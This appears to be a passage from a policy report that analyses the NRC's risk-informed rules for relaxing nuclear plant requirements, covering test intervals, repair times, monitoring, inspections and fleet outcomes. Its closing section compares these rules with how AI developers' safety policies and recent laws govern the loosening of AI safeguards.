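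Licensees can rarely observe equipment in accident conditions, so the NRC accepts the closest available evidence, which can be a test under similar conditions, a trend in a measurement such as battery voltage, or the crew's performance in training. A test can mislead if staff adjust the equipment beforehand in a way that helps it pass. In *Testing and Maintenance of Equipment Important to Risk* (2026), the NRC tells its inspectors to look for this practice, called preconditioning. If a mechanic lubricates a sticky valve on the morning of the test, the test doesn't show whether the valve would have worked the day before.

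The licensee does not have to report the results to the NRC. It only has to keep them at the plant for inspectors.

### Introducing a change in stages

A licensee can introduce a change everywhere quickly if it can show that the uncertainty is low. The NRC expects a slower, phased approach when the uncertainty is higher and the change, such as a new testing or inspection program, affects equipment across the plant.

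Suppose a licensee wants to test 40 valves every six years instead of every two, and starts with ten of them. If the seals harden after five years, only those ten valves can fail and go unnoticed for long. But the licensee won't discover the hardening until the first six-year tests. If it extends the interval for the next ten valves after two years, it will do so without any test results from the first ten.

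Each stage should therefore last at least as long as the new interval, unless the licensee tests a few valves from the first group early. The guide does not specify a minimum length. Long stages postpone most of the savings, so licensees have a reason to keep stages short.

### Using the Maintenance Rule

Licensees already monitor much of this equipment under 10 CFR 50.65, known as the Maintenance Rule, which the NRC issued in July 1991. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC's Nuclear Maintenance Rule*, the rule required owners to evaluate periodically whether their maintenance was effective, but did not require new maintenance methods or change how often plants did preventive maintenance. A licensee sets performance criteria, such as a maximum number of failures over a certain period, and more closely monitors equipment that misses them.

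A licensee can use this monitoring for Principle 5 if it is detailed enough. It often covers a whole train of equipment, such as a pump with its valves and power supply, while the change affects only one valve. In that case, the licensee can add the valve to its existing program instead of creating a second one.

It is hard to show how much the rule has improved reliability. The NRC (1997) acknowledged that it could not definitively separate the rule's effect on equipment performance and unplanned shutdowns from other influences on licensees.

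### What one plant can learn from its own failures

A single plant has too few failures to reveal a moderate decline in reliability. Suppose a plant tests each of its two diesels every month, for a total of 24 tests a year. Each diesel fails 0.5% of its tests, a tenth of the rate in the earlier examples. If that rate doubles, it reaches 1%.

| | 0.5% of tests fail | 1% of tests fail |
|---|---|---|
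| Expected failures at one plant | One in about 8 years | One in about 4 years |
| Chance that one plant has no failures in a year | 89% | 79% |
| Chance that one plant has no failures in ten years | 30% | 9% |
| Expected failures at 100 such plants | 12 a year | 24 a year |
| Chance that 100 plants have 18 or more failures in a year | 6% | 91% |

A year without failures is almost no evidence either way, because it is likely whether or not the failure rate has risen. Even ten such years would not rule out the higher rate. One failure is also weak evidence of an increase, since it could easily happen at either rate. But if 100 plants pooled their results and treated 18 failures as a warning, they would probably detect the increase within a year, with only a 6% chance of a false alarm if nothing had changed.

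If the approved change is less frequent testing, it also slows down the monitoring. With tests every three months, the plant gets eight results a year instead of 24. If faults develop at a steady rate while a diesel stands idle, they have three times as long to develop before each test, and the share of tests that fail triples to about 1.5%. The expected number of failures is still 0.12 a year, because there are a third as many tests. The licensee therefore has to count failures per test, because the yearly count would not show that its diesels had become three times as likely to be broken when the grid failed.

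A plant can learn more from its few failures by investigating them. If a diesel generator fails because of a worn part that the other diesel also has, the licensee should act even if the failure rate looks normal. Measuring start times at every test can also reveal that a diesel is taking slightly longer to start each month, which a record of passes and failures may not show for years.

Monitoring can check inputs to the PRA, such as failure rates and repair days, but not ΔCDF itself. Suppose all 93 units operating in early 2022 had the CDF of the first example plant, and all of them adopted its longer diesel repairs. We would expect a core-damage accident among them every 320 years instead of every 384, a difference no monitoring program could detect.

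Common-cause failures are also too rare to track at a single plant. If one in 20 of the failures in the table disabled both diesels at once, this would happen about once in 170 years at one plant and about once every 20 months across a hundred plants.

### Sharing data between plants

The industry already pools data on some kinds of slow damage. US boiling water reactors have relied since 2002 on a joint program to track how radiation makes their vessels brittle, according to the Nuclear Plant Journal (2019). EPRI (2025), the industry's research institute, described a similar program for neutron-absorbing materials in spent fuel pools. That program combines inspection results from plants around the world, and the NRC has approved it as an alternative way to meet the agency's requirements.

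For Principle 5, the NRC asks licensees to integrate their monitoring with existing site and industry programs, or at least coordinate it with them. It does not require plants that make the same change to pool their results. That seems like a missed opportunity, because many plants make similar changes and each has too little data of its own to judge them.

Pooling works only if the plants' equipment and tests are similar, and it can hide a problem at one plant. If the diesels at one of the 100 plants failed ten times as often as the rest, the expected total would rise only from 12 to 13 failures a year. But that plant would average more than one failure a year, so its staff should soon notice. Pooled data are therefore better for finding a small decline at many plants than a large decline at one.

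### Test intervals that licensees set themselves

Monitoring matters more when the NRC does not review each change beforehand. In a surveillance frequency control program, the NRC approves the method once, and the licensee then decides how often to carry out many of the tests in its technical specifications. The tests stay in the specifications. The program covers most tests on a fixed schedule, but not those triggered by an event or a plant condition, or those that another program already controls (Federal Register, 2009).

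More than 80% of operating plants had such a program by 2018, according to the Nuclear Energy Institute article *NRC Grants Plants Flexibility in Maintenance Checks*. By early 2022, all 93 operating units had one.

The steps are in NEI's *Risk-Informed Technical Specifications Initiative 5b* (2007):

1. The licensee chooses a test and a new interval, and checks whether it has promised the NRC to keep the old one.
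2. Analysts estimate the risk increase from this change, and from all the changes under the program together.
3. They repeat the calculation with the affected equipment's failure rate while idle tripled, including its share of common-cause failures.
4. A panel of plant experts considers these results along with the equipment's history, the manufacturer's advice and other evidence. It can approve the change, reject it or require a phased introduction.
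5. The licensee makes the change, monitors the equipment and periodically reassesses the interval.

The limits are stricter than for a request that the NRC reviews:

| Increase | ΔCDF per year | ΔLERF per year |
|---|---|---|
| One change, using the PRA | Below 10⁻⁶ | Below 10⁻⁷ |
| One change to equipment outside the PRA, using a pessimistic estimate | Below 10⁻⁷ | Below 10⁻⁸ |
| All changes under the program | Below 10⁻⁵ | Below 10⁻⁶ |

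Each change must therefore fall in Region III. These limits are firm, so a licensee whose estimate is too high must choose a shorter interval or keep the old one. The last row is a cumulative limit, which Regulatory Guide 1.174 lacks.

However, some changes don't count toward the cumulative limit. When the licensee updates its PRA, it may stop tracking changes that added less than 5 × 10⁻⁸ to CDF and 5 × 10⁻⁹ to LERF. It also doesn't track changes to equipment outside the PRA. Twenty such changes, each just below the limit of 10⁻⁷, could add almost 2 × 10⁻⁶ to CDF. The real increase would probably be smaller, because the estimates are pessimistic. The panel can also approve a change for qualitative reasons if the estimated risk is too high only when the failure rate is tripled.

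Three rules can stop or reverse an extension:

- Before extending an interval again, the licensee needs three satisfactory tests in a row if the current interval is six months or less, or two if it is longer.
- If equipment fails a test after an extension, the licensee must assess whether the longer interval contributed. If it did, the panel must restore the previous interval.
- If an updated PRA shows that the changes exceed the limits, the licensee must adjust the intervals.

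The first rule is a weak check because a component that failed one test in five would still pass three in a row about half the time. The second rule is stronger because it depends on finding a cause, but a licensee may struggle to show that one failure resulted from the longer interval. NEI acknowledges that collecting statistically meaningful data can take several years. Because licensees keep their monitoring results at the plant, outsiders can't easily tell how often a panel has reversed a change.

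### Repair times that licensees calculate themselves

A second program lets licensees use extended repair times, called risk-informed completion times, when equipment is out of service. The NRC allows this if the licensee assesses and manages the risk under another industry method, NEI 06-09-A.

The licensee enters the plant's current condition into its PRA, including any other equipment out of service. It calculates how long the repair can last before adding 10⁻⁵ to the probability of core damage or 10⁻⁶ to the probability of a large early release. The repair may take that long, up to a maximum of 30 days. If the plant's condition changes, the licensee must recalculate.

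At the second example plant, having one diesel out of service raises CDF by 9 × 10⁻⁵ per year. A 30-day repair would add 7.4 × 10⁻⁶ to the probability of core damage, so the licensee could use all 30 days. If a cooling pump also failed on day 10, the two outages together would raise CDF by 3 × 10⁻⁴ per year. The first ten days would have used 2.5 × 10⁻⁶ of the allowance, and the rest would last about nine more days. The licensee would therefore have to restore some of the equipment by day 19 or follow the shutdown requirements in its technical specifications.

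A single outage can add ten times as much risk as Regulatory Guide 1.177 allows for a permanent extension. In return, the licensee must account for all other equipment that is out of service, which a fixed repair time does not require. To limit the risk at any one moment, the licensee also can't voluntarily begin an outage that would raise total CDF to 10⁻³ per year or LERF to 10⁻⁴ per year.

By the end of September 2025, the NRC had approved this program for 65 units, about two-thirds of the US total, and was reviewing applications for six more, according to its *Semiannual Status Report on the Licensing Activities and Regulatory Duties*. These figures do not show how often the units use the extensions. The agency had suspended its approval of the industry's standard application in November 2016 because staff reviewing individual plants had found areas that needed more work, according to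 NRC's *Draft Revised Model Safety Evaluation for Traveler TSTF-505*.

### What the NRC checks afterwards

NRC inspectors at Exelon's Byron plant in Illinois thought that changes to test intervals also needed an evaluation under 10 CFR 50.59, and the agency issued a violation. Its regional office upheld the violation on appeal, but in July 2018 the NRC agreed with the industry and withdrew it. NEI estimated that the original decision would have affected more than 270 changes nationwide, including 14 at Byron. The evaluations would have given licensees a second chance to notice a mistake, but NEI argued that they would have duplicated existing work.

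Inspections are now the main outside check on these changes. Under the NRC's 2026 procedure, inspectors at most sites examine 30 to 35 routine and post-maintenance tests a year. The procedure suggests they consider including tests whose intervals the licensee has changed. For these, they check the risk limits, the panel's approval and the equipment's record, but they do not have to review the PRA analysis in depth. They could therefore confirm that a risk estimate is below 10⁻⁶ without discovering that the model behind it is wrong.

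A separate inspection procedure covers risk assessments for maintenance, including the calculated repair times. Those times depend on the PRA matching the plant, since an error in the model can give the licensee too much time for a repair. In the May 2026 version of the procedure, two of the inspectors' samples at most sites "should include a deeper review" of how the licensee keeps its PRA up to date. The September version only recommends that inspectors review this for selected samples, "as necessary." NRC staff have also told the commissioners that a wider set of revisions would reduce direct inspection hours by 38%. Less inspection would weaken Principle 5 in particular, because licensees do not send their monitoring results to the agency.

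The agency's own reviews can also miss problems. The NRC Office of the Inspector General (2026) investigated an amendment that appeared to let some plants test certain valves for leaks every six years instead of every two. The amendment also removed the requirement to test the valves after they had operated and after a cold shutdown. These valves keep high-pressure reactor water out of pipes designed for much lower pressure. If the valves fail, the pipes can break outside the containment, and the plant can lose water it needs to cool the core.

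The investigators did not substantiate an allegation that the NRC had abandoned its CDF limit of 10⁻⁴, and they identified no immediate safety issue. But the NRC had not questioned why the application contained no risk information, although it considered the valves important to risk. It also had not adequately explained why it was departing from technical positions it had held for decades. The agency has approved or is reviewing similar requests from other plants.

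The NRC reviewed this change as an ordinary amendment. If the licensee had approved the change itself under NEI's method for test intervals, it would have had to check whether less frequent testing could make this kind of accident more likely. On that point, NEI's method is stricter than the NRC's review was.

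## What use since 1998 has shown

Single cases can't show how well the guide has worked across about a hundred reactors over almost three decades. The 1995 policy behind the guide had three aims: better safety decisions, more efficient use of NRC staff, and less unnecessary burden on licensees. There is fairly good evidence that the burden fell. The effect on safety is much harder to establish, partly because nobody set up a way to measure it when the guide was new.

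GAO raised this problem in March 1999, eight months after the guide came out. It found that the NRC had no comprehensive strategy for using risk information, only a catalog of about 150 tasks without performance measures. The agency also had no plan to record how safe each plant was beforehand for later comparison. The NRC, the Nuclear Energy Institute and the Union of Concerned Scientists all doubted that the agency could demonstrate an effect across the industry. GAO concluded that the NRC would have to show any effect plant by plant.

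The NRC adopted a plan in October 2000 and updated it regularly. But the agency's chairman still listed GAO's recommendation for a strategy as open when he reported to Congress (Diaz, 2005), although he thought the NRC was meeting the recommendation's intent.

### Approvals and refusals

The NRC does not seem to publish a total for requests decided under the guide. It does count applications for two of the largest programs that rely on the same approach. By the end of September 2025, the NRC had these totals, counted by reactor unit:

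| Program | What it allows | Submitted | Approved | Under review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-informed completion times | Longer repairs, based on the plant's current risk | 71 | 65 | 6 |
| 10 CFR 50.69 | Less testing and paperwork for safety equipment that matters little to risk, and more attention to other equipment that matters a lot | 73 | 67 | 6 |

The approved and pending applications add up to the number submitted, so the NRC has not refused any, unless it leaves refused and withdrawn applications out of its count.

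A refusal rate near zero is consistent with either strict or lenient reviewers, because licensees often meet the staff before they apply, and a weak request may never reach a formal decision. According to Zoulis, the staff asked for an extra meeting before the feedwater exemption, the first under the faster review process, to make sure the application would cover the points the licensee's panel had raised.

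Licensees were slow to apply. The rule behind the second program took effect in December 2004, but the NRC's count of applications begins in 2014. In 1999, officials from ten utilities had given GAO reasons for caution. One small company had too few years left on its license to recover the cost, and another was busy replacing its steam generators. The South Texas plant's operator had won approval to relax quality assurance for less important equipment, but other regulations kept it from getting the benefits it expected.

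### Costs and savings

The amount of equipment involved can be large. GAO reported that the traditional rules covered about 635 valves and 33 pumps at one plant. The utility's analysis found that 515 of the valves and 12 of the pumps, almost 80% of the total, had little effect on risk, and the NRC let the utility meet the requirements for those at longer intervals.

Claims about savings come almost entirely from the industry. The Nuclear Energy Institute's *The Nexus Between Safety and Operational Performance in the U.S. Nuclear Industry* (2020) credits risk-informed programs with more flexible maintenance, fewer unimportant inspections and shorter refueling outages. The average refueling outage is about a third as long as it was in the 1990s, but better planning also helped shorten outages. The institute does not estimate the savings in dollars.

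The best evidence that licensees save money is that they keep applying. The programs are voluntary, and a licensee has to pay for a good PRA, a peer review and the application before it gets any benefit. Licensees have now done this for repair times at about two-thirds of US units. They probably wouldn't have done so if they expected to lose money, but their applications don't show how much they save.

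It is less clear whether the NRC uses its own staff more efficiently. In fiscal year 2025 it finished 99% of its reactor licensing reviews on schedule and 98% within its resource estimates. But those figures cover every kind of request, so they don't show that risk-informed reviews are quicker. The first exemption under the faster process saved staff time, but licensees have made little use of that process. The NRC reported receiving one request under it between April and September 2025, and in August it held workshops on how to expand the use of the process.

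The NRC also has to pay for its own risk models. The Office of the Inspector General's *Evaluation of Proposed NRC Modifications to the Probabilistic Risk Assessment Process* (2017) describes an attempt to find a cheaper option. Staff estimated that maintaining the agency's SPAR models would cost $5.4 million in fiscal year 2019. Switching to the licensees' models would cost $6.5 million to $16.9 million that year, and would probably still cost more in 2025.

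A steering committee of senior managers also stopped work on a third option, relying on the licensees' results, because it feared for the agency's independence. That was sensible, since the agency's and the licensees' estimates of the risk from serious violations have differed by a factor of about 8. But the inspector general found that the staff had never finished the cost analysis, and that licensees were reluctant to share detailed cost information.

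### How the fleet has changed

By most measures, US reactors run much better than they did in the 1980s. These figures are from the Nuclear Energy Institute, which took them from the NRC and from the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), a body the industry set up to raise its own standards:

| Indicator | Earlier | Around the time of the guide | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unplanned reactor shutdowns per year, all plants | 285 in 1988 | 80 in 1998 | 44 in 2018 |
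| Median share of full output that units could supply | 62.7% in 1980 | 91.1% in 2000 | 93.4% in 2018 |
| Units in the NRC's best performance category | – | About 75% in 2000 | 100% at the end of 2019 |
| Units meeting availability goals for three standby safety systems | – | 98% in 2004 | 97% in 2018 |

The annual number of unplanned shutdowns fell by 241 between 1988 and 2018, and 85% of that drop had occurred by the end of 1998, the year the NRC issued the guide. The number fell by a factor of 3.6 from 1988 to 1998 and by a factor of 1.8 from 1998 to 2018.

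The last row most closely measures what the guide affects, because longer repairs make standby equipment less available. It has barely changed, which is hard to reconcile with the institute's claim that every indicator from INPO and the NRC improved over 20 years. But an indicator that starts at 98% has little room to rise.

The NRC's research office is more cautious than the industry. Thaggard, who directed the office's risk analysis division, reviewed 51 measures of safety in *Perspective on Safety Improvements for Commercial Nuclear Power Plants*. Eight had clearly improved, including accident precursors and the frequency of grid failures. One had worsened, 32 showed no trend, and the rest looked favorable. Thaggard concluded that plants had become safer since 2000, but by less than in the 1990s.

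The measure that became worse was the time it takes to restore power after a grid failure. This matters for the guide's most common kind of example because the diesel generators have to run longer when the grid stays down longer, and a plant with one diesel under repair has less backup power. A licensee that based its request on older recovery times would underestimate the increase in risk.

### Why core damage frequency fell

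According to the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's average CDF fell by a factor of ten after the early 1990s. Some of the drop came from analysts replacing pessimistic assumptions with more realistic ones, which lowers the estimate without changing the plant. Thaggard also points out that the trend covers only accidents that start inside the plant. Earthquakes, storms and other external hazards can add significantly to the total.

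The institute tried to remove the effect of changing models. Its contractors took the NRC's current models of six plants and ran them twice, once with recent data on equipment and initiating events and once with data from before the risk-informed programs:

| Plant type | CDF with older data | CDF with recent data | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Westinghouse 4-loop | 9.8 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.45 × 10⁻⁵ | 6.8 times |
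| Babcock & Wilcox | 7.5 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 3.5 times |
| Combustion Engineering | 6.6 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ | 5.1 times |
| General Electric BWR4 | 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.47 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.7 times |
| General Electric BWR5 | 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.40 × 10⁻⁵ | 3.1 times |
| General Electric BWR6 | 4.6 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 4.6 times |

The average improvement was a factor of 4.3. This is good evidence that the plants became safer, at least against the accidents in the models. The institute attributes the whole difference to risk-informed initiatives, but the method can't show that. Swapping old data for new captures everything that changed in between, including better training, pressure from INPO and the replacement of worn equipment.

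Fewer initiating events reduced CDF by a factor of 3.0 on average, and more reliable components reduced it by a factor of 2.1. Equipment was out of service for testing and maintenance slightly more often, which raised CDF slightly. The institute attributes this mainly to risk-informed programs that allow longer repairs and more maintenance while the reactor is running. The most direct effect of these programs was therefore a small increase in risk, as expected under the guide, but larger improvements elsewhere outweighed it.

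The institute replies that more maintenance during operation makes equipment more reliable. Suppose a diesel used to fail 5% of the time and was under repair for another 1%. Now it fails 2.5% of the time and is under repair for 2%, so the chance that it is unavailable has fallen from about 6% to 4.5%. The fleet data don't show whether the extra maintenance caused the better reliability. If it did, the relaxation was a clear success. If reliability would have improved anyway, the diesel could have been unavailable only 3.5% of the time, with repair time still at 1%, and the relaxation reduced the gain.

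The fall in CDF also means that the guide now allows increases that are larger in proportion to a plant's existing risk. The limit of 10⁻⁴ on total CDF has not changed since the 1997 draft, as the NRC Office of the Inspector General noted in 2026. The Westinghouse plant in the table was almost at that limit with the older data, but all six plants are far below it with recent data. The largest Region II increase, 10⁻⁵, would more than triple the BWR5's CDF and still leave it at about a seventh of the limit.

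### Reviews of how the NRC uses PRA

In a survey of NRC staff that GAO published in January 2000, almost half of respondents thought risk-informed regulation could be effective, but only about a quarter believed that the staff had accepted it.

The broadest later review is the NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Evaluation of NRC's Use of Probabilistic Risk Assessment* (2006). A contractor, Scientech, concluded that the agency had "largely achieved" the objectives of the 1995 policy and generally used PRA appropriately. But Scientech mostly checked whether the NRC had started the activities the policy called for, and did not assess whether they were effective. It also called efficiency and agreement on how to combine PRA with traditional methods a continuing challenge. Sixteen years later, the staff's long argument over defense in depth in the feedwater exemption suggested that this challenge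 remained.

Scientech's two formal findings were about gaps in the NRC's control of its own tools, though the agency expected licensees to document and control their PRAs. First, inspectors' offices were using incompletely documented versions of the SPAR models, sometimes for a month or more. Second, the NRC lacked clear quality requirements for the software that runs the models. Testers checked new versions of the software mainly by comparing their results with an older version's, which can't reveal faults in new features.

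In a peer-reviewed study, *The Nuclear Industry's Transition to Risk-Informed Regulation and Operation in the United States* (2007), Kadak and Matsuo found that utilities that adopted risk-informed operations improved markedly on INPO's indicators, and that the extra flexibility did not seem to harm safety. This is more useful than a fleet average because it relates performance to what each company did. But well-run companies were probably more likely to invest in PRA, so their results may have improved for other reasons.

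The NRC could now run a better comparison, because units joined the repair-time program at different dates and about a third had not been approved by September 2025. Analysts could measure how repair days and equipment failures changed at each unit after it joined, then compare those changes with the changes at units that had not yet joined. Accidents are too rare for this comparison to reveal an effect on them, but it would test the forecasts on which the approvals rest.

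### Has risk information mostly loosened requirements?

Critics complain that the NRC uses risk information mainly to relax its rules. There is no complete count of changes in each direction, but the main uses of PRA give a rough picture:

| Use of PRA | Direction | Extent |
|---|---|---|
| Rules on failed shutdowns (1984) and total power loss (1988) | Stricter | All plants |
| Plant-by-plant searches for weaknesses, begun in 1988 | Stricter in effect, because licensees fixed some of what they found | All plants |
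| Test intervals set by licensees | Mostly looser | All 93 units by early 2022 |
| Repair times calculated by licensees | Looser | 65 units |
| Equipment treatment under 10 CFR 50.69 | Both | 67 units |
| Alternative fire protection rule (2004) | Both | About half the fleet |

Most uses of PRA to tighten requirements came before the 1995 policy. Scientech gave six examples of PRA supporting new requirements and marked three as predating that policy. A fourth, the Maintenance Rule, dates from 1991. The critics therefore seem to be right about the main programs since 1998, although the NRC continued to use PRA to study operating experience and generic safety problems.

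One cause is the backfitting rule, which makes it hard for the NRC to add requirements. According to GAO, NRC staff recommended in December 1998 that risk-informed regulations be voluntary, partly because it would be very difficult to show that compulsory ones met the rule's test. The staff also worried that requiring them would make existing plants look less safe. Some commissioners objected that a voluntary approach would create two classes of plants under two sets of rules. The NRC still kept the voluntary approach, which mainly attracts companies that expect to gain from it.

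The defenders' best example is fire protection. Licensees that chose the alternative rule had to examine the plant as it was, and most did not rely on exemptions from the old rule. The Nuclear Energy Institute reports that almost all of these licensees made physical changes that lowered CDF. Compared with a hypothetical plant that fully met the old rule, about half the plants had a lower total risk, and the combined risk of the group was roughly 50% lower.

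These are the licensees' own estimates, and fire models contain many pessimistic assumptions that can distort a comparison. About half the plants did not report a reduction. Still, the program shows that risk analysis can lead to better protection when licensees have to study the whole problem. A request to extend one repair time doesn't require such a study, so it is much less likely to uncover a weakness elsewhere.

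Defenders also argue that dropping unimportant work frees people to concentrate on equipment that matters. This is plausible, but it depends on how the licensee uses the savings. The guide doesn't require the licensee to spend any of them on safety.

### How other regulators use the risk estimate

In 2011 the International Atomic Energy Agency's safety advisory group published a similar method in *A Framework for an Integrated Risk Informed Decision Making Process* (INSAG-25). Like the NRC's guide, it combines probabilistic and deterministic analysis and requires monitoring afterwards. It is meant for safety decisions generally, not only changes to a licensing basis, and it explicitly includes organizational factors and security. It has no equivalent of the NRC's three regions, because each country sets its own criteria. In 2020 the agency published more practical advice in *Considerations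 on Performing Integrated Risk Informed Decision Making*.

INSAG-25's broader list covers some things a PRA leaves out, such as the quality of a plant's management. But it has no numerical limits, so a licensee has less idea which requests will succeed.

Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation has numerical targets in its *Safety Assessment Principles for Nuclear Facilities* (2014), but a company that meets them may still have to reduce risk further. British law requires it to reduce risk as far as is reasonably practicable. It can stop only when the cost of a further reduction would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

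This would affect the request for 14-day diesel repairs at the second example plant. Without a temporary generator, the proposed change met the NRC's yearly limits but not its limit for a single outage. If the repairs were short enough to meet that limit too, the NRC would have little reason to ask for a generator. A British licensee would still have to provide one unless it could show that the cost was grossly disproportionate to the risk it removed.

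## How AI safeguards are relaxed today

An AI developer does not need approval from any US agency to loosen a safeguard on a model. It decides for itself, under a safety policy it wrote, whether to narrow a misuse filter, open a restricted model to more customers or relax a security control. Current laws mostly require the developer to publish the policy, follow it and explain major revisions.

The developer can also loosen a safeguard indirectly, by removing the requirement for it from the policy or by raising the capability level at which the requirement starts.

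The companies wrote these policies mainly to strengthen safeguards as models become more capable. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) describes the thresholds of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind as triggers for escalating safety requirements. The clauses on relaxing safeguards are short and scattered.

### Anthropic

The most relevant clause is in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026; the latest version is apparently 3.4, effective July 8). Every three to six months, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report that describes its models' safeguards and explains whether the benefits justify the remaining risk. Anthropic must then keep its practices in line with that description "or track and report noteworthy changes and deviations." It should also make "a strong attempt" to ensure lasting changes do not significantly increase risk.

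This is similar to Principle 4, but Anthropic doesn't define "significantly," and temporary changes are exempt. The company generally reports a change after making it, in the next Risk Report. Each report describes the situation as of a date up to 30 days before publication, so a change made just after that date could go unreported for about seven months.

Anthropic's current protections against AI help with known chemical and biological weapons include filters, access controls and security measures. The company may change the details, but it promises that it "will maintain equally or more robust measures over time." Taken literally, this is stricter than Regulatory Guide 1.174, which permits small increases in risk. But Anthropic itself judges whether a new filter is as robust as the old one.

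Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, approve each Risk Report and decide whether to go ahead with a model. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company. The two officials can only propose revisions to the policy, which the board must approve after consulting the Trust. Anthropic must publish the new version, with a list of changes, by the day it takes effect.

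About once a year, an outside party checks whether Anthropic followed its main procedures, but not whether its decisions were good. An outside review of a Risk Report's reasoning is required only if the Trust asks for one, or if the report both covers a "highly capable" model and omits important information from its public version. A model is highly capable if it crosses Anthropic's threshold for automating AI research.

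That definition may already be causing problems. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic said in a stock market filing on November 10 that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. A day earlier, Anthropic had written that its newest released model did not meet the threshold, though the company was uncertain. The review requirement depends on a particular model crossing the threshold, so it is unclear whether the filing triggers a review.

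### OpenAI

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets the company's own standards, and its *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) explains how it meets legal requirements. In August 2026, OpenAI announced a rewrite of the *Preparedness Framework*, so the version 2 clauses described here may not last.

Under version 2 of the framework, a model that reaches a "High" capability threshold cannot be released until it has safeguards that sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm. A model that reaches a "Critical" threshold also needs them during development. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI leaders, recommends safeguards. Senior management accepts or rejects the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision. Revisions to the framework go through the same process. The framework has no separate test for removing an existing safeguard.

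The newer framework commits OpenAI to documenting why a model's remaining risk is acceptable before accepting it, "including reasonably foreseeable conditions under which the justification may no longer hold." If the justification relies on a filter, anyone who later wants to loosen the filter can see what depended on it. This record serves the same purpose as a nuclear licensee's search for the original reason behind a requirement. OpenAI does not promise to make the justification public.

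According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, OpenAI reviews the framework at least every 12 months. The head of safety systems, the chief information security officer and the general counsel are among those who can propose updates.

In November 2026 OpenAI added a series of reviews, described in its *Managing frontier AI risk*. A model must pass one review before it moves from research to use by staff, and another before public release. During research, OpenAI keeps the model in a closed environment without live internet access and can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. During staff use, it tests the model's alignment and monitors its behavior closely. After release, it focuses mainly on preventing misuse and misaligned behavior at scale.

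OpenAI is also working toward safety cases, or structured, evidence-based arguments about risk, for the training of its most advanced models. In September, *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called them an "aspirational north star." OpenAI published initial guidelines for them but acknowledged that making them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power would be hard, because each new level of capability brings new complexity.

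OpenAI holds its reviews when a model enters a new stage, but a developer can relax a safeguard within a stage. If OpenAI loosened a filter six months after release, the change would get a comparable review only if the company chose to hold one.

### Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework works similarly. Under the 2025 version, if a model had reached a critical capability level, the company could make it generally available only after a corporate governance body judged its safety case adequate. After release, the company would update the safety case as it learned more, and might update the safeguards too. The framework did not set a separate standard of proof for weakening a safeguard.

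### When a competitor has weaker safeguards

All three companies have kept the option to relax their safeguards in response to less careful rivals. Under Regulatory Guide 1.174, a nuclear licensee can't justify a weaker containment by pointing to a less safe plant elsewhere.

OpenAI's clause has the clearest conditions. OpenAI may lower its own requirements in a capability area if it can rigorously confirm that another developer has released a model with High or Critical capability in that area without comparable safeguards. Before doing so, it must judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also acknowledge the change publicly, keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to support its claim that they are.

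Anthropic's 2025 policy had a similar exception, which Mengesha calls a relaxation of commitments rather than an improvement in mitigation. The current policy makes the exception part of the general decision process. If Anthropic considers industry-wide risk high but goes ahead partly because its own models add little to that risk, it must compare its safeguards with its competitors' and explain how the comparison affected its decision. If this argument is a major factor in the decision, the board and the Trust must both approve the Risk Report.

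Anthropic has also committed to delaying development in two situations where competition is a weaker justification. If it has a clear lead with a highly capable model, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If every competitor with such a model can make that argument, Anthropic will delay until its own protections are at least as good as theirs.

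In 2025, Google DeepMind described its mitigations as recommendations for the industry as a whole. It wrote that its own adoption of them might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones.

The argument for these clauses is that a filter does little good if an attacker can get the same help from another company's model. But every developer can say this about every other. If five companies each remove a filter because an attacker could use the other four models, no filters remain, even though each removal seemed to add almost no risk. OpenAI's condition that it stay more protective than the other developer slows this process, but companies may still settle just above the level set by the least careful one.

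### What the law requires

GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by a research center on AI policy, notes that company frameworks served as a foundation for the main laws on frontier AI. This may be why the laws mostly deal with frameworks and not with individual safeguards. The last row shows the nuclear process for comparison:

| Rule | Notice | Justification | Prior approval |
|---|---|---|---|
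| California's SB 53 | The developer publishes the revised framework within 30 days of a material change | Published with the framework | No |
| New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect on January 1, 2027 | Similar to California's | Similar to California's | No |
| EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI | The developer gives the EU's AI Office the updated framework within five business days | A changelog with reasons, and an updated report on a model if the case for accepting its risk no longer holds | No |
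| White House accord of September 2026 | Voluntary | Voluntary | No |
| NRC license amendment | Before the change | A full application | Yes |

SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers that build the largest models and have yearly revenue above $500 million. They must comply with the frameworks they publish, and the state attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. A developer that quietly dropped a safeguard it had promised in its framework would break the law. But it could revise the framework instead, whereas a nuclear licensee can't rewrite the regulations it must follow. The state does not decide whether the developer's justification for the revision is good enough.

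The EU code is the closest to the nuclear process. If a deliberate change to a model undermines the reasons for accepting its risk, a developer that has signed the code must reassess the risk and update its report before it puts the changed model on the market. The developer need not wait for the AI Office to agree with the analysis. It is less clear whether loosening a separate filter around the model counts as changing the model.

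The White House accord is voluntary. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists internal controls, audits and board oversight among the accord's subjects. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Reuters reported in December that the six companies had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the month, and that minimum standards for internal controls were due by January 31, 2027. Auditors could check whether a company followed its own process when it relaxed a safeguard. That would be a real improvement, but it would not require the company to ask permission.

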